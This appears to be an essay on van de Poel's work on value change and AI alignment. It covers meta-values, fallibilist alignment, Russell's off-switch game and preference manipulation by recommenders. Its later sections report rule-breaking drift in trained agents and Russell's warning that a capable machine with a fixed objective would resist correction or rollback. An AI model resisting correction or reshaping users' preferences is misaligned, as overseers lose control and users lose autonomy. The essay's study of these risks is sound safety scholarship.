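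Van Der Weij and colleagues propose finding a value-robust design by listing several sets of values that people might hold and choosing the option with the best average score across them. Suppose one design scores 9 out of 10 on today's values but 3 if privacy becomes much more important, while another scores 7 in both cases. The second has the higher average, 7 against 6, and choosing it means giving up two points today to protect against that change. But a third design that scored 10 today and 5 later would average 7.5 and be chosen over both, even if 5 was too low to be acceptable. They also say that a robust design should remain "good enough" under each set of values, which the best average does not guarantee. A simple average also treats every set as equally likely, when nobody may know how likely any of them is.

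### Do values change, or only beliefs about them?

In 2020 van de Poel tied value to reasons rather than to people's attitudes. Two years later he and Kudina described values as tools that people make, which means people can also change them. But if values depend on reasons, a society that changes its mind may just be correcting or making a mistake about what is valuable.

*Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) separates the question of why a society's values changed from whether the change was good. His example is the contraceptive pill in the Netherlands. When it arrived around 1963, conservative sexual morality was still the public norm, but many people's personal values had already begun to shift. Condoms had existed for centuries, so the pill must have done more than make casual sex possible. Doctors had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives because unreliable ones could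 lead to abortions, but the pill was reliable. Women could also take it for medical reasons, which made it less of a taboo. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women were using it. This explanation leaves open whether the new morality was better or worse than the old.

Whether moral values themselves can change depends on what they are. If they are desires, they change easily, but then discriminatory desires would count as values too. Some philosophers therefore count only the desires that people would endorse on reflection, which would exclude a smoker's desire for cigarettes if the smoker would rather not have it. Van de Poel doubts that any such refinement is enough. He cites the philosopher Graham Oddie, who shows that people who care about one another can come to share desires by adjusting to each other. If one is an egoist, however, everyone may end up wanting what the egoist wants. Realists, who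 hold that values exist independently of anyone's mind, can say that a whole society is wrong, but they find it hard to explain how a value could change.

Van de Poel proposes understanding values as beliefs about what is good. On this view, a change in values is justified if new information or experience justifies the change in belief. Wind turbines are a clear case, because neighbours' health mattered all along and designers only had to learn that turbines could harm it. He takes a similar view of the contraceptive pill. People's opinions about sex changed, but he sees nothing that would have made the same conduct wrong before the pill and right after it. He does not rule out that moral values themselves change in other cases.

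This fits awkwardly with the article he wrote with Kudina, in which they attribute value change more to new situations than to new beliefs. In the case of sustainability, people rightly saw little reason to limit emissions before industry could alter the climate, and new facts then gave them a reason to. A realist could answer that people already had a reason not to ruin the earth for later generations, and that it now applies to more of what they do. The two articles are compatible if basic reasons stay the same but what they require changes with the world, and people revise their evaluative tools to keep up. Explainability would then be a new tool that serves the old purpose of letting people challenge decisions that affect them.

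The proposal creates a problem for van de Poel's 2020 definition, which depends on distinguishing what is valuable from what people believe to be valuable. Requiring the beliefs to be justified reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a justified belief can still be false. Keeping the distinction also helps him answer Klenk's objection that his account does not allow the values in a technology to change. A refrigerator with CFCs still embodies safety as its engineers understood it, but what people have good reason to demand of a refrigerator has changed. The mismatch that ValueChange studied arises because the old design has stayed the same.

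Van de Poel argues that the practical effect for designers may be much the same either way, because a product that seems right today may become unacceptable. The distinction matters more to someone deciding whether to adjust a system already in use. Text mining might show that people write less about privacy than they used to, but not whether they have learned that privacy matters less or have only grown used to losing it. In the second case, an engineer who followed the trend would remove a protection that people still have reason to want.

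## What changing and uncertain values mean for AI alignment

An AI system that keeps learning can lose a protection without any engineer deciding to remove it. For example, a system that learns from its users might share a little more of their data each month because they rarely object. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (2023), van de Poel asks how people can keep control of systems that change this way.

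### Why adaptive systems surprise their designers

Van de Poel distinguishes three causes of unintended consequences. Designers may be careless and overlook effects they could have foreseen. They may take care but lack knowledge that nobody could reasonably have had, which he calls epistemic ignorance. Or the outcome may still be open when they finish because it depends on later events and choices outside their control, which he calls indeterminacy. Ignorance and indeterminacy are greater for AI than for most technologies because artificial agents adapt. Van de Poel considers designing for values necessary because it makes designers more careful, but he does not consider it enough.

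Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, imagine a tax office that wants an algorithm to select returns for officials to check. To avoid bias, the designers leave out ethnicity, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The algorithm may still learn bias from unrepresentative data or from officials' past judgments. Even if the designers remove those sources, it may come to disadvantage one group through a pattern that nobody wrote and nobody can see by inspecting the network. The designers can make this less likely by having the algorithm optimise for a fair selection of cases as well as for the amount of fraud it finds, but they cannot rule it out.

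### The case against artificial moral agents

Researchers in machine ethics propose giving AI systems moral reasoning so that the systems keep their own development within moral limits. Van de Poel objects that nobody is close to building artificial moral intelligence, partly because nobody fully understands what human moral ability consists of. He adds that if responsible AI required such intelligence, the right response would be a moratorium on AI.

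His other objection is that even if engineers succeeded, moral reasoning would not supply missing knowledge or settle outcomes that are still open. It may also make surprises more common, because systems that people build to control their environment more closely tend to become more complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, a fault in one part quickly affects the others.

This second objection does not depend on how good machines become at ethics. Even an excellent doctor cannot foresee every side effect of a new drug. But a good doctor stops prescribing the drug when patients fall ill, and an AI system that could recognise harm might react sooner than a distant human overseer. So moral ability is not enough to prevent unintended consequences, but it may still help limit them. The objection also counts to some extent against van de Poel's proposal, since monitoring adds complexity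 too.

### Meta-values

Van de Poel wants people to have "meaningful human control" over how AI systems evolve. The phrase comes from the debate on military drones, where it means that a person should decide whether to kill, with adequate information and time to think. He applies it to changes in a system rather than to each decision the system makes.

This control requires what he calls meta-values, which constrain how a system may evolve rather than what it does in a given task. He suggests four:

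- Reversibility: people can undo a change. The tax algorithm could store earlier versions of itself, so that the office can return to one of them.
- Adaptability: people can adjust the system while it is in use.
- Transparency: people can find out how and why the system came to behave differently. This is separate from explaining a particular decision to a taxpayer, which the office may also have to do.
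- Accountability: someone has to answer for how the system has evolved.

Van de Poel wants engineers to build meta-values into a system as hard constraints, for example as unchangeable technical norms, so that the system cannot lose them as it learns.

Fairness and the avoidance of harm are not on Van de Poel's list, because what counts as fair or harmful depends more on the setting than what counts as reversible does, and is more likely to change. He agrees that people are very unlikely ever to want unfair or harmful AI. But if the tax office made today's fairness metric permanent, it could not correct it later. He would have designers embed fairness in the ordinary way and leave it open to revision.

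The difference is one of degree, because people also disagree about accountability, such as whether the tax office should answer to a minister, a court or the taxpayers. A government could also respect the meta-values and still deliberately make a fair system unfair, as long as it keeps records and stores the old version, so laws and institutions have to prevent that.

Van de Poel doesn't expect meta-values to prevent every unintended consequence. He regards introducing a new technology into society as an experiment whose results nobody fully knows beforehand. People should then ask whether the experiment is acceptable, and they need rules and institutions for conducting it responsibly.

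He also wants designers to leave room for human intervention, which engineers often try to eliminate. On some chain saws, for example, the chain runs only if the user presses a lock-out switch as well as the rear handle, which makes it hard to saw off a hand by accident. Van de Poel accepts this restriction because the gain in safety justifies it. In many other systems he would allow more freedom, so that users can follow their own priorities and later users can follow new values. He admits that this makes misuse easier, but thinks the freedom is sometimes worth that risk.

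### Designing over a system's whole life

Umbrello and van de Poel turn these ideas into a procedure. Designers follow the usual steps of value sensitive design up to prototype testing. They then monitor the system after launch and repeat the steps if it develops in an undesirable way. The procedure separates values a design should promote, such as public health, from values it should respect, such as autonomy. Designers pursue the promoted values as far as possible and treat the respected ones as limits.

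Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate this with an app that Germany's public health institute launched in April 2020. Users donated data such as their resting heart rate and sleep, which the institute used to map possible COVID-19 infections. Designers can protect privacy in such an app by technical means, such as replacing names with pseudonyms, but they cannot determine in advance how people will behave. Employers might require staff to use a tracing app, users might switch off their phones to hide contacts, and some might feel safe enough to stop keeping their distance. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore recommend trials of increasing size, as with new drugs. Delay during an epidemic also leads to deaths, but they warn that launching without trials may be unwise.

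### The case against real-time alignment

Value alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions, preferences or values. One possible response to value change is real-time value alignment, in which the system continuously tracks what people currently want or value and adjusts to it. Van de Poel argues against this approach in *A Fallibilist Approach to AI Value Alignment*, a lecture he gave at the University of Hamburg in January 2025. He does not seem to have published it as a paper, and the public abstract only outlines the argument.

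He starts from the claim that every technology, not only AI, can be out of line with people's values. Society therefore has other ways to achieve alignment than making the machine track values. In the tax office, for instance, legislators could strengthen the right of appeal. He then argues that nobody can be sure what AI should be aligned with, so real-time alignment may lead to harmful optimisation, in which a system pursues the wrong target all too effectively. He proposes three principles:

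- Adopt fallibilism about the target of alignment, meaning that any belief about the right target may be mistaken and must stay open to correction.
- Concentrate on preventing serious misalignment rather than on achieving perfect alignment.
- Keep AI under human control, even at the cost of full alignment.

Two other works support his worry. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, warn that aligning AI with observed human behaviour can introduce statistical biases, which tracking behaviour more closely would not avoid. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) models mathematically how an AI agent with catastrophic values can get past an imperfect alignment technique. In the model, this depends on the true values and the technique's accuracy.

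### A machine that knows it may be wrong

The following invented example is not van de Poel's. A city uses an AI system to choose between two plans for safer streets. Plan A puts face-recognition cameras everywhere, and plan B adds street lighting and a few ordinary cameras. The system estimates an 80% chance that security should come first and a 20% chance that privacy should.

| | Security first (80%) | Privacy first (20%) | Weighted average |
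|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | −200 | 40 |
| Plan B | 60 | 50 | 58 |

A system that optimises only for the likelier values chooses A, because 100 is more than 60. But a system that weighs both possibilities by their probability chooses B, because A averages 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 and B averages 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58. Tracking values in real time would not help here if the system treated its best current guess as certain.

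Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, offers the strongest reply to van de Poel. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he agrees that people can rarely specify objectives completely and correctly. He proposes machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine would already avoid plan A.

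It would also have a reason to consult people. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Russell and three co-authors analyse a robot that can act, shut itself down or let a human decide. If the human is reasonably rational and the robot is uncertain what the human wants, the robot has an incentive to let the human switch it off. In the city example, if the system can ask someone who knows which values are right, it will carry out A in 80% of cases and B in the rest, for an average of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90. That is 32 points more than it would average by choosing B without asking.

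Another of Russell's examples, in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), shows how a machine could learn from what a person does. A woman values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51, but her robot does not know this. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Two staples would earn her the most at first, $1.02, but the robot would infer that she wants staples and make 90, for a total of $46.92. If she gives up two cents and makes one of each, she teaches the robot that she values them about equally, and it makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.

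These results answer van de Poel's objection to optimising for a single best guess. But the woman knows what she values, and her values stay the same. An official whom the city's system consults may simply share the prevailing view that security comes first. If she always approves plan A and the system obeys her, the average falls to 40, which is worse than if the system had not asked her.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

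The choice in the example also depends on the estimated 80% chance that security should come first. Plan A has the higher average once that chance exceeds about 86%. At 90%, A averages 70 and B averages 59. Officials who can't tell whether the chance is 80% or 90% can't tell which plan has the higher average. Van de Poel's second principle still favours B, because B is acceptable under both sets of values.

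A defender of Russell could average the two estimates, but this requires a further guess about how credible each one is. If both are equally credible, the chance is 85%, and B wins by 58.5 to 55. If the higher estimate is three times as credible as the lower one, the chance is 87.5%, and A wins by 62.5 to 58.75.

The machine's list of possible values may also omit some that matter. Russell notes that his guarantees hold only under certain assumptions about the machine's initial probabilities. If the machine assigns zero probability to some set of values, no evidence can raise it. In 1900, a list of values for an energy system would probably not have included sustainability. Engineers can reserve some probability for "something else", but they cannot calculate how well a plan would score on a value that nobody has thought of.

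Russell's machine also defers to people only while it expects to learn something. Russell acknowledges that if uncertainty about the goal can never be resolved, the machine can average over the possibilities and behave as though it had a fixed goal. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit that the robot acts on its own subjective beliefs about what the human wants. A machine with misplaced confidence in those beliefs could fail to ask. Van de Poel's main addition to Russell's argument is his third principle, which would keep people in control whatever the machine's estimate of what they want.

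His principles also have difficulties. People rely on their values to decide which misalignments are serious, so they can be wrong about that too. And almost any plan would be a disaster under some imaginable set of values, so designers trying to avoid disasters still need some idea of which values are plausible. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides. Plan A might be seriously misaligned for a political dissident but convenient for a shopkeeper.

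Human control also raises the question of who has it. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) objects that direct control would concentrate power in a small elite at the AI companies or a clique in government. The essay also grants that direct control has an advantage, because if the technical side of alignment works, what remains is the familiar problem of restraining powerful people, and society already has many mechanisms for that. Van de Poel's accountability requirement is meant for this problem, but it only helps if the people in control have to answer to somebody else.

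### Which changes AI may follow, cause or prevent

Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, want AI systems to adapt as values evolve, but not to react to every choice. If society becomes more concerned about sustainability, for example, a system may need to rank it above other values. But someone who cares about the environment may drive to work in a storm and make up for it by not driving at the weekend. A system that updated on the drive to work alone would wrongly conclude that this person cared less about the environment.

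Tzeng and Dignum also warn that reducing human control makes a system more likely to depart from its intended values. This warning brings their position closer to van de Poel's. He too wants systems to change when values do, but wants people to decide on the change. This protects against a system that misreads a trend, but people can be slow. An agency may keep an outdated algorithm for years because nobody has the time or money to revise it.

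Both positions become harder to apply if the system helps to cause the changes it follows. Russell gives the example of social media algorithms that learn to make people's clicks more predictable, rather than just to show people what they like. One open problem he lists is how to ensure that AI has no incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. A real-time system that changed preferences in this way would appear perfectly aligned.

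In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann, a researcher on AI alignment, argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges legitimacy by how a change came about, not by whether the new value is good. In her examples, Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz, spends weeks listening to it, and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love it because a cult manipulates her with psychological techniques and drugs. Daniel directed the process and could have stopped at any time, but Elsa could not. Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system keeps showing videos about it, is somewhere in between.

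AI can also prevent legitimate change by applying existing criteria too effectively. A recruiter who reads job applications may notice a quality the firm had never thought to look for. An AI system that ranks applications by the firm's current criteria will not take that quality into account, and the firm may never learn that its criteria were too narrow. This supports van de Poel's case for keeping people involved, because correcting a belief about values requires someone to notice that it is wrong.

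Ammann's test works better for individuals than for societies. Nobody directed the change in Dutch sexual morality after the contraceptive pill arrived, and no one person could have stopped it, but that does not make it illegitimate. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, raise a related problem about people who give feedback to AI. Alignment should take account of legitimate changes in their moral reasoning but ignore changes due to inattention or bias. A system that records only their latest answers cannot distinguish the two kinds of change.

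### Permanent constraints and old versions in practice

Van de Poel requires meta-values to be immutable, which is hard to achieve in a trained model. Training adjusts the weights that determine the model's behaviour, so later training can weaken values that earlier training instilled. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, agents that were initially aligned drifted when they were repeatedly rewarded for breaking the rules.

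Van de Poel's first objection to machine ethics would be weaker if teaching a model to reason about ethics improved how it acts in situations unlike those in its training. But a constraint is hard only if it holds in every situation and survives later training, and developers cannot establish that from good behaviour in the situations they have tested.

Engineers can more easily enforce meta-values outside the model. A company can keep copies of old weights, record every change and require a person to approve each update, whatever the model has learned. But the company can also remove these measures. They also fail if the company publishes the weights, because it cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

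Restoring an old version of an AI system does not undo the system's effects on society. Van de Poel recognises this and requires only that the system's evolution be reversible, since he considers it unrealistic to require that all its consequences be reversible too. If the tax office restores last year's algorithm, it will stop making this year's mistakes, but a family bankrupted by a false accusation will still be bankrupt. People whose views a recommender has changed will keep those views and may no longer want the old version back. The old version also embodies old values, so restoring it after ten years might undo a harmful drift but also bring back a standard of privacy that society has since rejected.

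### Systems that surpass people

In the 2023 chapter, van de Poel wrote that AI surpassing humans and taking over did not seem a realistic worry, at least for the foreseeable future. He saw more reason to worry about systems that were not intelligent enough for their tasks. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) took the danger of losing control much more seriously, but he also denied that general-purpose AI was close.

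AI has since advanced quickly. METR, which evaluates AI models, has found rapid growth in the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. AI does not yet surpass people at everything, but designers can no longer safely assume that van de Poel's remark holds.

His argument for human control starts from the fact that AI systems adapt, so it does not rest on that remark. But his method of control assumes that people can restore an earlier version whenever they choose. Russell warns that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective would defend itself against interference, which could include attempts to restore an older version. Van de Poel's meta-values do not provide a way to prevent this. Russell's proposal gives the machine a reason to accept correction, so designers who follow van de Poel may also need something like it.
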